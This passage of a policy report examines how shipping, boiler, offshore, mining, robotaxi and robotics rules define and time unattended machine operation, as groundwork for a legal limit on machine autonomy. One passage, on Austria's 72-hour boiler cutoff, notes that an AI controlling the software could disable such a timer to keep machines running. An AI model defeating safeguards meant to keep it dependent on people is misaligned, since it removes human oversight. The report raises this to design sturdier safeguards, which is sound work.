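A law could count the hours a machine runs with nobody there, instead of how often people intervene. Several industries have had rules on this for decades. Ships sail overnight with empty engine rooms, steam boilers run for up to three days between visits, and some offshore oil and gas platforms go for months without a crew.

### Ship engine rooms

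Engineers once kept watch in a ship's engine room day and night. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from the United Nations agency for shipping, described the extra precautions a ship should have before engineers left the engine room empty for part of the time. Binding rules followed in SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. They took effect on September 1, 1984, according to the US Coast Guard.

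Under the SOLAS text in *Essential Requirements for Unattended Machinery Space (UMS) Ship* (2024), a ship with an unattended engine room must be as safe in all sailing conditions, including maneuvering, as one with a staffed engine room. The regulations also cover fire precautions, flooding, control of the engine from the bridge, communication, alarms and automatic safety systems.

Suppose a ship's generator overheats at night. An alarm alerts the duty engineer, who may be asleep in a cabin. If nobody responds within a limited time, another alarm calls the other engineers. If the fault is immediately dangerous, the safety system shuts the generator down automatically. The main engine stops automatically only if continuing to run could lead to serious damage, a complete breakdown or an explosion, because a ship without propulsion is itself in danger.

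The SOLAS treaty doesn't specify how many hours a ship's machinery may run unattended. It does require the wells that collect leaking water to be large enough for normal drainage during the unattended period, so the length of that period affects how a shipyard builds the ship. Classification societies, which inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards, set more detailed rules. DNV, a Norwegian classification society, marks suitable ships with the notation E0 or AUT, according to its *Unattended machinery spaces*.

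The evidence on DNV's time limit for unattended operation is thin. A reader commenting on Marine Insight's *What are the essential requirements for unattended machinery space (UMS) ship* quotes DNV's rules as requiring enough automation for 24 hours unattended, or for the ship's longest continuous operation if that is shorter. Another reader gives a maximum of 16 hours. They could both be right if a ship must be able to run unattended for 24 hours but may do so for only 16.

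The trials mainly test the alarms. In 1971 the IMO recommended testing a new fire-detection system with simulated smoke or flames while varying the engine's operation and the ventilation. DNV surveys ships that carry its notations every year. The Dutch government's instruction, Overheid.nl's *ItoRO no.17 UMS requirements*, also requires the crew to test the equipment every four months and keep the evidence on board. A smoke test is good evidence that an engineer would be alerted to a fire, but it doesn't show how long the engine would run if the engineer never came back.

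### Steam boilers

A steam boiler can burst if its water runs low and the metal overheats, so an attendant used to stay beside it. Austrian law still requires constant presence by default, but an attendant may leave an automated boiler where this is safe. The explanatory notes to Austria's boiler ordinance, BMWFJ's *Automatisierter Betrieb von Dampfkesseln* (2012), report that leaving small and medium-sized boilers unattended has become normal because it saves their owners money.

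Shell boilers pass hot gas through tubes surrounded by water. The current European standard, published in Slovenia as SIST's *Shell Boilers* (2025), refers to recommendations for running them for up to 24 or 72 hours without human intervention. An earlier edition, BSI's *Shell boilers*, mentioned only 72 hours.

British guidance shows most clearly what equipment a machine needs to go longer between checks. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024) describes five degrees of supervision. With very basic controls, an operator has to stay within sight and earshot of the alarms. A boiler that reliably shuts itself down needs an operator on site who can reach it within five minutes. With better equipment and somebody to answer alarms, either on site or at a monitoring center, the operator needs to visit only once a day.

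To go 72 hours between visits, a boiler needs two further abilities:

- It must check the chemistry of its water automatically at least every 24 hours, and monitor its water treatment plant continuously. On a daily visit, an operator could do these tests.
- It must shut down by itself if it loses contact with the monitoring center. A boiler with daily visits only has to sound an alarm.

CEA describes the 72-hour arrangement as "extremely rare", because risk assessments reveal unforeseen problems and the monitoring equipment is expensive. Yet Bosch's *Requirements for operation of high-pressure boiler systems without constant supervision* (2024) states that all the company's shell boilers are suitable for 72 hours. The boiler may therefore often be suitable for the longer interval even when the equipment around it is not.

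How long a machine may run unattended can depend on individual components. In Röthenbach, Germany, the owner of a planned plant for liquefying biomethane applied to run its boiler for 72 hours at a time. In its report, *Prüfbericht zum Erlaubnisantrag nach §18 BetrSichV* (2024), the inspection body TÜV SÜD asked for proof that the burner's control unit and flame sensor were suitable for continuous rather than intermittent use. Without that proof, the boiler could run for only 24 hours at a time.

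TÜV SÜD also proposed that an attendant check the boiler in person at least every 72 hours, and within an hour of each start. The attendant would sign a logbook to confirm that the boiler was in proper condition, and an expert would examine the controls and safety devices every six months. These checks are in addition to official inspections. BG RCI's *Prüfung Dampf- und Heißwassererzeuger* (2019), from a German accident insurer, gives maximum intervals of one year for an external examination, three years for an internal one and nine years for a strength test.

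### What the boiler attendant does

The Austrian ordinance requires regular checks of the fuel supply and of the limiters, which cut off the heat when the temperature, pressure, water level or flow passes a set value. An expert has to test the water every three days unless instruments monitor it continuously. RIS's *Betriebsregeln für Dampfkessel ohne ständige Beaufsichtigung*, the ordinance's operating rules, also requires the attendant to inspect the boiler in person at least every 72 hours.

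Austria can also enforce the interval without an inspector. If no attendant checks the boiler for 72 hours, it must shut itself down safely and signal a fault within the next two hours. According to BMWFJ, somebody then has to restart it on site.

Owners can instead physically trigger every limiter once a month and let the boiler shut down. The automatic cutoff then doesn't apply. The attendant must still visit every 72 hours, but nothing stops the boiler if the attendant forgets.

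A boiler may count as unattended for three days, but an attendant must be reachable the whole time and able to get to a gas or oil boiler within two hours. For solid fuel the limit is ten minutes, because burning wood can't be turned off like a gas flame, though the inspection body can agree to extend it to an hour.

### Offshore platforms

Some offshore platforms have nobody on board most of the time. People on a larger host platform or on shore monitor the wells, and a crew visits to do maintenance. *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (Nielsen, 2016), a study for Norway's petroleum directorate, divides these platforms into five types.

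| Type | Description | Design period without people | Typical time between visits | Work on board per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complex, with process equipment and a helicopter deck | 1–5 weeks | About a day to a week | Not given |
| 1 | Simpler, with a helicopter deck | 2–3 weeks | 2–4 weeks | 5,000–6,000 hours |
| 2 | Simple, with no helicopter deck | 3–5 weeks | 3–5 weeks | 1,500–3,000 hours |
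| 3 | Minimal, with no crane | 6 months to 2 years | 6 months to 2 years | Under 500 hours |
| 4 | One or two wells on a small deck | Not given | Half a week to 2 weeks | Not given |

If a full-time worker puts in about 1,800 hours a year, a Type 1 platform needs roughly three workers and a Type 3 platform less than a third of one. The Type 3 figures are theoretical and exclude work on the wells, which on that type requires a drilling or service rig.

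Engineers reach these low numbers mainly by removing things that need attention. They install fewer machines, choose corrosion-resistant materials that rarely need repainting, and avoid safety equipment that would need inspection. When a part fails on a rarely visited platform, the crew replaces the whole module instead of repairing it there. This saves hours on the platform, but somebody still has to make the replacement module and perhaps repair the old one on shore. A law based only on hours worked on site would leave out that labor.

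The number of visits can also be a poor guide to how much help a platform needs. Type 4 platforms are the simplest, yet crews may visit twice a week because the platforms are near shore and easy to reach by boat. Crews visit some of the complex Type 0 platforms almost daily because the rules don't allow certain older designs to run unmanned continuously. Nielsen notes that these visits may last longer than the work justifies.

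Legal definitions are looser than the engineers' types. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1990), a British minister said that 40 installations were registered as "not normally manned". The criteria included the number of visits needed for normal operation and the number of people likely to be on board. More recently, the trade newspaper Upstream reported that British offshore safety law does not define a normally unattended installation, because the safety requirements are the same as for a staffed one. The operator states the platform's status in its safety case, the document it submits to the Health and Safety Executive to justify its arrangements.

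Norway calls such platforms "simpler facilities". IADC Lexicon's *Simpler Facilities* describes two types. Those with emergency quarters are "normally not manned". People may board those without accommodation only for maintenance, in daylight and in suitable weather. Neither definition limits the number of hours or visits.

The industry wants to go further. Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor, planned a platform with only two short maintenance campaigns a year, according to Oilfield Technology's *Statoil chooses unmanned wellhead platform concept*. The *Normally Unattended Facilities white paper* from IOGP, an association of oil and gas producers, explores how to run more complex facilities the same way.

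### Three ways to time a machine

| | Ship engine room | Steam boiler | Offshore platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is timed | Hours with nobody in the engine room | Hours since the attendant's last check | Weeks or months between visits, and sometimes hours of work |
| What resets the clock | An engineer's return | A check at the boiler | A crew's visit |
| Who certifies | A classification society | In Germany, an inspection body reports and a public authority decides on the permit | In Britain, the operator states the status in a safety case |
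| What happens on a breach | No automatic stop for running too long; alarms and shutdowns respond to faults | With Austria's timed cutoff, the boiler shuts down within two hours | No general time limit to breach |

Only the boiler rules come close to what a limit on autonomy would need, because they set a time limit in hours, define an act that resets the clock and specify what happens if nobody performs it.

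### Turning a minimum into a maximum

All these rules set the minimum equipment a machine must have before people may leave it. A limit on autonomy would instead cap how long a facility is able to run after they leave. Permission to run a boiler unattended for 72 hours is evidence that it can safely run for at least that long, but it might be able to run for 720. To find the maximum, an inspector would have to withdraw the staff and wait for something to stop, which is much more disruptive than checking an alarm.

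Several parts of the boiler rules would work well for other machines. Unattended hours are easier to define than levels of autonomy, and an outside body can check them. Austria's rules also require a tamper-proof logbook and distinguish between a boiler that an attendant visits and one that an attendant watches continuously but remotely. A law on factories could copy that distinction, so that a plant with a remote control room would not count as unattended.

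The timed cutoff would be especially useful against an owner who ignored the rule. If no mechanic had checked a robot fleet for 72 hours, the robots would stop, and the owner would lose output before any inspector arrived. But the machine would depend on people only because of the timer. A boiler that stops after 74 hours still has fuel, water and working parts, so anyone able to disable the timer could keep it running, including an AI that controls the software or a robot that can reach the switch. A part that wears out and that only a person can replace therefore serves the safeguard described at the start of this report better than a timer does.

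The wording would also have to change. The European boiler standard requires an on-site "manual reset" to restart a boiler after a safety lockout, and the attendant must physically check the boiler first. Its drafters had no reason to consider whether a robot might do the reset, so a limit on autonomy would have to specify that a human does it. The limit would also have to address remote resets, which operators already do on some Type 3 platforms after looking at the equipment through cameras.

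The equipment lists are harder to reverse. An inspector could treat automatic water testing as a sign that a boiler can run unattended longer, but banning it would make the boiler more dangerous without necessarily making it much more dependent on people. More visits can also put people at risk, particularly offshore. Nielsen found no reports of injuries causing lost work time on Denmark's unmanned platforms. Norway's rule, Havtil's *Design of simpler facilities*, requires designers to keep "the need for crew and number of visits" as low as possible. A law that required more human work offshore would contradict it.

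In the European Union, a limit might also have to apply to owners rather than manufacturers. CLAP's *Guideline I-20* (2016) bars national governments from adding requirements for the design or installation of safety systems on approved boilers intended to run without continuous supervision. Governments can still regulate how owners operate these boilers, as Austria did with its 72-hour rule. By analogy, an EU country could probably restrict how long a factory runs unattended more easily than it could restrict the sale of machines that can run unattended.

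### When a visit becomes a formality

Owners already have a commercial reason to keep visits short. IPESearch's sales text *Babcock Wanson unattended boiler operating systems* says that the user need only respond to alarms and make "a very simple check every three days". The check doesn't interrupt the boiler, and the user acknowledges it to the control system. This is convenient and may be safe, but it leaves people very little to do in the interval that the law controls.

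A boiler that runs all year needs about 122 checks at 72-hour intervals (8,760 ÷ 72). If each takes half an hour, they add up to 61 hours a year, so one full-time worker could check about 30 boilers. Repairs and expert inspections would add to the work, but the routine visits would preserve few jobs and little skill.

A Type 3 platform may go two years without a visit and still need several hundred hours of maintenance when the crew arrives. The boiler needs visits far more often, but the platform may need several times as much labor as the boiler's routine checks. A limit based only on the time between visits would therefore restrict the platform but not the boiler, and the platform's owner could comply by sending someone every three days to press a button.

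## What do Western Australia's remotely operated mines show?

The simplest offshore platforms can go months without a crew because engineers have removed most of the machines that need attention. The iron ore mines of the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, still use hundreds of large machines, many of them driverless. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers to the south, plan and monitor their work.

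The Anglo-Australian company Rio Tinto runs 17 of these mines. They use more than 360 self-driving trucks, about 84 percent of the company's truck fleet there, and nearly 40 autonomous drills, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. Published counts go out of date quickly, and Rio Tinto's web page *Automation* still lists "more than 130" trucks. Fortescue, another iron ore company, had 183 self-driving trucks at its two Pilbara hubs in an older count by Mining Technology. The world total had passed 3,800 by 2025, with China first and Australia second, according to GlobalData figures published in MINE.

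Rio Tinto moves ore from its mines by rail, using about 200 locomotives on more than 1,700 kilometers of track. iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous train makes first solo pit-to-port delivery* reports that the company received regulatory approval for driverless trains in May 2018. Rio Tinto says the system became fully operational in June 2019.

### One load of ore

One of the trucks can carry 300 tonnes. A load of that size goes through six stages between the rock face and the port:

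1. An autonomous drill bores holes in the rock. A controller in Perth can plan a whole shift's work for up to eight drills at several mines.
2. A charge truck calculates how much explosive each hole needs and pumps it in. People presumably still set off the blast, as they do at Rio Tinto's Oyu Tolgoi mine in Mongolia, where the blasting team now uses a drone for an inspection it used to do on foot.
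3. A person in an excavator or loader fills the haul truck. Caterpillar and Komatsu, which make most of the world's driverless trucks, are developing loaders and excavators without operators.
4. The truck follows a set GPS course, and its lasers and radar detect obstacles in its way. Perth has about one controller for every 25 trucks.
5. Other staff in Perth control the plant at the mine.
6. A train takes the ore to port with about 28,000 tonnes on board, or more than 90 truckloads. Staff in Perth set its route, according to the Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, and computers then drive it across 42 public level crossings. Staff also watch through cameras on the locomotives and control some of the port's work remotely.

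The trucks also need fuel, tires, good roads and people to recover them when they break down. The state's code of practice for these machines, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), tells mine planners to allow for refueling and recovering broken-down equipment when they control access to autonomous areas. Tires are dangerous to work on because they are huge, hold gas under pressure and can explode if they overheat. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026) therefore recommends consulting tire, wheel and rim technicians about the risks.

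The roads need constant work too. The BBC's reporter saw a couple of driverless trucks that could not handle rough ground. People drive the water carts that spray the roads to keep dust down, except for one driverless cart that Rio Tinto is testing. Somebody also has to keep the trucks' digital map up to date, because an outdated survey plan could send a machine into an unauthorized area.

At Greater Nammuldi, a complex of three mines, more than 50 trucks drive themselves. At Perth's usual ratio of trucks to controllers, they need about two controllers on duty. Around 400 workers are on site at any one time, and although not all of them look after trucks, the site is far from running without people.

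### The code and the regulations

Western Australia treats autonomous mining as a question of workplace safety. Mine operators, equipment makers and the state's mines department spent 18 months writing its 2015 code of practice, according to Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining*. They also held a workshop with the international committee drafting ISO 17757, a safety standard for autonomous earth-moving machines, to keep the two documents consistent.

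The code is not binding in the way a regulation is, so a company may use another method if it is at least as safe. But a court can treat the code as evidence of what people know about a hazard and how to control it, and an inspector can cite it when ordering a company to improve or stop its work.

The 2015 code explains how to prepare a project management plan, which a company had to submit before opening an autonomous mine. A company adding autonomous machines to an existing mine had to submit an addendum. The plan covers the limits of the system, its safety functions, training and the investigation of failures. It also covers maintenance, key roles, and "interactions and tasks within the autonomous area". A regulator interested in how much a mine depends on people could start an inventory of human work from those last three parts, although the code asks for them to prevent injuries.

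On March 31, 2022, the Work Health and Safety Act 2020 replaced the safety provisions of the 1994 mining act under which the department had issued the code, as Mining Magazine reported. The Government of Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022* (2022) now require 45 days' notice before a mine introduces or substantially changes "externally-controlled" mobile machines or production drills. The company must describe the design, safety features, operating limits, risks and planned operations.

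The company may not start the work until the regulator has acknowledged the notice and the 45 days have passed, and it must then do the work as the notice describes, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Notification of high risk mining activity*. Acknowledging a notice is a weaker check than approving a project, but a law on dependence could still copy the procedure, because the regulator learns of a change before the company has dismissed anyone. The law would need to add staffing to the information a notice must include, since the regulations don't list it.

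The 2015 code remains in use. The regulator's page for the code, WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, still describes it in terms of the 1994 act. However, an official listing for businesses, ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, presents it as a way to comply with current law. The regulator does not appear to have published a draft revision.

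The traffic code of August 2026 updates parts of the earlier code and refers readers to it for the rest. It replaces the project management plan with the 45-day notification. It adds water carts, explosives-charging units and road trains (trucks that pull several trailers) to the examples of machines that can be autonomous. It also tells companies to assess the risks of overwatered roads, the recovery of autonomous vehicles and "human factors", meaning how people behave around the machines and their controls.

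### Machines outside the code

The 2015 code has no levels. It calls a machine autonomous if it is intended to do its tasks "within a set of defined operations without human intervention or direct control", and semi-autonomous if it does only some of them that way. The same guidance covers both, so a company gains nothing by calling a truck semi-autonomous, unlike Tesla, which benefits considerably in California from declaring Level 2. Like the SAE levels, however, the definition doesn't consider how often a machine needs help, which is a drawback for a legal limit.

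The code also excludes several kinds of equipment and workplace. These exclusions make sense for a guide to the hazards of large machines moving around a pit, but they would leave serious gaps in a limit on autonomy.

| Outside the code | Example in the Pilbara | What a limit with this gap would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operations centers | The control rooms in Perth | A company replacing its controllers with software |
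| Purely remote-controlled machines | A machine that a distant operator steers | Machines that would need no new body if an AI took over the controls |
| Machines on rails | Ore trains, and the stackers and reclaimers that build and empty stockpiles | Most of the journey to port |
| Robots on a fixed base | Laboratory robots | Most robot arms in factories |

The last exclusion would weaken the limit most outside mining. The limit would cover a self-driving truck in a car plant's yard but not the robots bolted to the plant's floor. A data center could claim the exclusion for rails by mounting its repair robots on tracks between the server racks.

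Remotely controlled machines are a harder case for a limit on autonomy. The limit might reasonably exempt them because they need a person to steer them, but they already have the motors, cameras and communications that an AI would need to run them.

The 2022 regulations have a better definition for this purpose. They classify a machine as externally controlled if its operator is not on it or touching it, and they expressly include autonomous, semi-autonomous and remote-controlled machines. An inspector can check where the operator is without judging how intelligent the machine is. But the duty to give notice still applies only to mobile machines and production drills, so copying the whole rule would again leave out robots that are bolted down.

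The trains are regulated. Representatives of the national rail safety regulator helped supervise a 100-kilometer trial run, according to Mining Technology. But one agency deals with the truck and another with the train, and neither has to ask whether the mine, railway and port could together run without people.

### Accidents

Driverless trucks appear to have made mining safer, but too few figures are available to estimate by how much. Matthew Holcz, who manages Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines, told the BBC that the company's data "clearly shows" an improvement. Robin Burgess-Limerick, a University of Queensland professor who has analyzed incidents reported to regulators, described a "step change" in safety across the industry, but neither he nor Holcz gave the BBC an accident rate.

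Burgess-Limerick also described what goes wrong. Poorly designed screens have left workers in the field unaware of what was happening around them. Controllers can have too much to do, and people may take risks because they trust the machines to stop. Trucks have lost traction on wet roads because they don't detect moisture well enough.

The formula for stopping distance in the traffic code shows why water matters so much. On level ground, once the brakes are fully on:

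braking distance in meters = (speed in km/h)² ÷ (254 × friction factor)

The code uses a friction factor of 0.47 for a good dry road. At that value, a truck traveling at 40 kilometers per hour needs about 13 meters to brake to a stop. If water reduced the factor to 0.2, it would need about 31 meters. The code advises water cart operators to spray in patches and avoid soaking places where vehicles brake. The safety of a driverless truck can therefore depend on the judgment of a water cart's driver.

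In the most serious collision the BBC described, a train had broken down and workers were repairing its front end when an autonomous train ran into the back of it. The workers got clear before the impact but were badly shaken, according to Shane Roulstone of the Western Mine Workers Alliance, which represents workers in the Pilbara. The BBC does not explain why the second train failed to stop. The workers were on the track because the trains could not do the repair themselves.

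Accident reports are a poor substitute for records of how much the machines depend on people. Under the 2015 code's guidance, a company has to report a truck that fails to stop when the control room orders it to, but not a truck that fails to start. This makes sense for safety, since a stationary truck seldom hurts anyone, but an inspector measuring dependence would want to know about a truck that won't start until a mechanic arrives.

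### Jobs

Rio Tinto says nobody has lost a job because of automation. Some truck drivers have become controllers in Perth. Others have learned to operate excavators, loaders or bulldozers, or have moved to mines that still use ordinary trucks. Jess Cowie, a former driller, now directs autonomous drills from Perth and told the BBC that the work no longer involves dust, noise or time away from family. Before the trains became fully operational, Rio Tinto said it expected no redundancies from them in 2019.

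These statements are about dismissals, and a company can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Running all 360 trucks at once would take 360 drivers, compared with about 14 controllers at one per 25 trucks. Driving the trucks therefore takes far less labor, even if every former driver found other work at the company. Roulstone expects redeployment opportunities to shrink eventually and job losses to follow. The Mining and Automotive Skills Alliance, an Australian skills body, forecasts that the numbers of truck drivers, welders and flame cutters will fall by more than 10 percent by 2028, according to MINE.

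If each of Greater Nammuldi's 50 trucks needed two drivers a day, one per 12-hour shift, the site would have about 100 more people, or 500 instead of 400. On that assumption, automating the trucks cut the whole site's workforce by about a fifth. It removed nearly all the truck drivers but probably few of the people who refuel the trucks, change their tires or repair the roads.

### Counting people wherever they work

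When Rio Tinto opened its operations center, it compared the remote control of processing plants to using "a much, much longer extension cord", the Taipei Times (2010) reported. The comparison is accurate for the plants, which still need an operator as much as before, but at a similar console in Perth instead of at the mine. It does not fit the trucks, where one controller has replaced many drivers.

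A law that counted only people on site would treat both changes as making a mine less dependent on people. Western Australia already collects figures that could cause this mistake. Under the mines regulations, each mine must report every quarter the average number of people working there and the total hours worked "at the mine". Unless the regulator also counted hours in Perth, moving a console there would make the mine look less dependent on people than it is. A count could also make a mine look more dependent than it is, because an owner could keep cooks, guards and cleaners at a mine that no longer needed anyone to produce ore. The records would therefore have to show what each person does.

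Another rule in the same regulations shows how a headcount can work against the purpose of a limit. A site with quarry operations must have a human manager. If an average of more than 25 people a day carry out those operations, the manager needs a full certificate, which usually requires a degree or diploma. With 25 or fewer, a restricted certificate is enough, and it requires neither. This is reasonable when fewer workers mean a smaller, simpler site, but it could allow a highly automated site to have a less qualified manager as its workforce shrinks.

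The location of workers also affects the safeguard described at the start of this report, which is stronger when the necessary workforce is large, scattered and skilled. A few controllers in one building are easier to threaten or replace than hundreds of drivers spread over 17 mines. The controllers also work mostly through screens, so better software could take over their work without any new machines in the Pilbara.

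If the controllers walked out, the trucks might stop within minutes, because the 2015 code calls for systems that shut down safely when part of them fails. If the mechanics and tire fitters walked out, the trucks might run for days or weeks before enough broke down to halt the mine. A test based only on how quickly production stopped would therefore make the controllers look more important, even though the mechanics would be much harder to replace.

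## Do remote operators and software updates upset a classification?

Better software could replace the remote staff who help robotaxis and some humanoid robots, just as it could replace Rio Tinto's controllers in Perth. Such fleets are hard to classify because a regulator may not know how much the remote staff do, and a software update may end their work soon after the regulator decides.

### What seven companies would not disclose

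On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies that run self-driving vehicles in the United States: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The questions covered how often the staff step in, where they work, what qualifications they have and how long signals take to travel between them and the vehicles. Markey's office based *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) on the answers.

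All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. A law on dependence would need this figure more than any other in the inquiry. Markey has since asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate and promised a bill with reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Waymo did disclose how many people it has on duty. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* gives the figure as about 70 agents at any given time, for some 3,000 robotaxis:

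3,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 43 vehicles per agent

About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines. There are fewer than 43 cars on the road per agent whenever some of the fleet is parked or charging. Filling 70 posts around the clock would take roughly 300 people working 40 hours a week.

The ratio is a poor measure of how often the cars need help. If a request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or nearly three for every car in the fleet. They could also spend most of their shifts waiting, and the staffing record would look the same.

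### Advising a car and driving it

Waymo replied to Markey that its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They don't watch the cars for trouble either. A car contacts an agent when it meets an ambiguous situation, receives advice within seconds on average, and may reject it. Most of the time, Waymo said, the car resolves the situation itself before the agent provides any useful help.

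The one exception is a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents. The team can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to get out of a traffic lane, though Waymo said it had done this only in training.

Waymo relies on remote assistance, but Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can also take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. The difference between remote assistance and remote driving can move a car between SAE Levels 3 and 4.

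All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an incident investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. One incident can't show how often advice matters, but it shows that a remote agent can determine what a car does without touching the controls.

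Several companies said that their cars pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. That may be enough for safety, but a car waiting at the roadside for advice is no longer taking its passengers anywhere. A law on dependence would therefore count any human help that gets the car moving again, whether that is advice or remote driving.

### A humanoid with a person behind it

Some humanoid robots rely more on remote control. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before its launch, a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset controlled it during every chore she saw. The company said NEO would do some tasks by itself in customers' homes, and that owners could book an employee to guide it remotely through tasks it had not yet learned.

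A person watching NEO load a dishwasher would struggle to tell whether software or a remote operator with a headset was controlling it. The same command moves the same finger whichever one sends it. The robot uses its cameras in both modes, and it may send video over the internet even when nobody is steering, because a company can use the recordings to train its software.

Slow or clumsy movement isn't a reliable sign of a person, because software can also be slow and clumsy. Cutting the internet connection isn't a reliable test either, though it seems a better one. A remotely driven robot would stop, but so might one driven by software, either because the software runs in a distant data center or because the robot's maker programmed it to stop when it loses contact, like the cars that pull over. An autonomous robot would then look as if a person had been driving it.

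Reliable evidence of a remote operator is easier to find at the operator's office, in workstation logs and payroll records, than at the robot. But a regulator with authority over the house or factory where the robot works may have no authority over an office in another country.

### How the rules treat remote staff

The California DMV's 2026 rules for testing self-driving cars set different requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers. Germany has a separate ordinance for remote driving, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), which took effect in December 2025.

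| | California: remote assistant | California: remote driver | Germany: remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | None for the individual | Individual permit from the state | None for the individual, but the vehicle's owner must name each driver to the authority |
| Driver's license | Valid license | Valid license for the past three years, with limits on violations and crashes | EU, EEA or Swiss license for at least three years |
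| Location | No requirement | No requirement | In Germany |
| Vehicles at one time | No limit | No limit | One |

California had planned to require permits for assistants as well. In its statement of reasons, the California DMV says it dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants are not responsible for the driving. It also thought permits would be a burden because assistants change jobs often. The state will therefore have a list of named remote drivers and can track their number from year to year, while the companies keep the records on assistants.

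This is sensible if the aim is to keep bad drivers away from the controls. But a company that moved from remote driving to remote assistance would no longer need individual permits, so a state applying a law on dependence could lose track of a human role just as the fleet became more autonomous.

Companies must still tell the state how they decide how many assistants to have available. Since July 2026 they have also had to certify that staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, so somebody must be on duty even if the cars never request help.

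### Germany's remote drivers

Under the German ordinance, the remote operator is legally the driver. One of the first users is a Berlin car-sharing service that plans to deliver rental cars to customers' doors, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*.

The ordinance limits the combined delay in the video reaching the driver and the driver's command reaching the car to 0.2 seconds. If the delay is longer, the car must slow down so that it travels no farther during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds:

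permitted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ delay in seconds

A delay of 0.25 seconds lowers a limit of 50 kilometers per hour to 40. Motional told Markey that signals take about 0.3 seconds to travel from car to staff and 0.08 seconds to return, or 0.38 seconds in total. If Germany measured the delay in the same way, a remote driver with that connection would have to slow from 50 to about 26 kilometers per hour. Motional's staff only advise, and Markey's report found no research or federal standard on how much delay makes remote advice dangerous. Tesla, whose staff may drive, gave Markey no delay figures.

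The parts of the ordinance most relevant to a limit on autonomy concern staffing. An owner must have enough qualified remote drivers for the vehicles, employ them directly, and tell the authority at once when one leaves. If there are no longer enough, the authority must revoke the permit for the area where the vehicles operate. A company therefore can't dismiss its remote drivers and keep running the cars under the same permit.

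The ordinance leaves Germany's separate law on automated and autonomous driving untouched, so a company whose software was good enough could still seek approval under that law. The ordinance lets the authorities see the loss of human drivers but does not prevent it. It expires on November 30, 2030.

### How one download can replace the staff

A remotely driven robot lacks only the software to choose its commands. Once a company has that software, it can send it to every robot in a fleet overnight, and the remote drivers may no longer be needed the next day. The drivers' work can speed up the software's development, because each hour of remote driving gives the company another hour of training examples.

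Suppose a company runs 300 humanoids that unload trucks. In January each robot has its own remote driver. In June a software update lets the robots do the work themselves, and the company keeps only a few remote assistants. At Waymo's ratio of 43 machines per assistant, it would need seven people on duty instead of 300. The robots look the same and have the same parts as in January.

A software update doesn't change the work of the mechanics, who still replace a robot's worn joints and hands. A classification based on repair and supply would therefore be more stable than one based on control, at least until robots can do the repairs themselves.

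### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 already gives vehicle regulators a system for deciding when a software update needs official attention. It covers cars, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles in the countries that apply it. Many of these countries use type approval, in which an authority tests a design and its approval covers every vehicle built to that design. Without the regulation, an update could leave a car with an approval for software it no longer runs.

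The regulation deals with this partly through an identifier called the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Steering comes under Regulation 79, for example, so a car's R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to its steering approval. Glama's copy of *UN Regulation No. 156* shows that the manufacturer must be able to check that the software on a vehicle matches its identifier, and must keep data that reveal whether anyone has altered the software. A change of settings counts as an update, which matters because a company could install an autonomous mode in advance and switch it on later.

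Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to consider three things, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021):

- whether the documents behind the approval need changing
- whether the original test results still cover the vehicle
- whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its approval

It also has to record the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect and whether anyone sought official approval. An update that fixes a spelling mistake on the dashboard can be released without approval, while one that changes how the car steers may need it.

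The manufacturer makes this assessment itself. The authority mainly checks that the company has a sound assessment process, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. This lets companies fix faults quickly, and an authority could hardly test every update to every car. But a limit on autonomy that relied on this arrangement would have the same weakness as one that let companies declare their own SAE levels.

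Amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on June 4, 2026, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). A working paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets them as requiring an identifier for every type approval that a manufacturer assesses when updating registered vehicles, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. A robot law could use a similar identifier for the software that determines who controls the machine, so that an inspector could compare the version on a robot with the version in its permit.

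### "Substantial modification" in the EU

Factory robots come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on a manufacturer's legal duties for the affected part, including reassessing whether the machine meets the safety requirements. The modification can be physical or digital, so a software update can qualify.

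The definition is narrow, however. It covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also make it necessary to add either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

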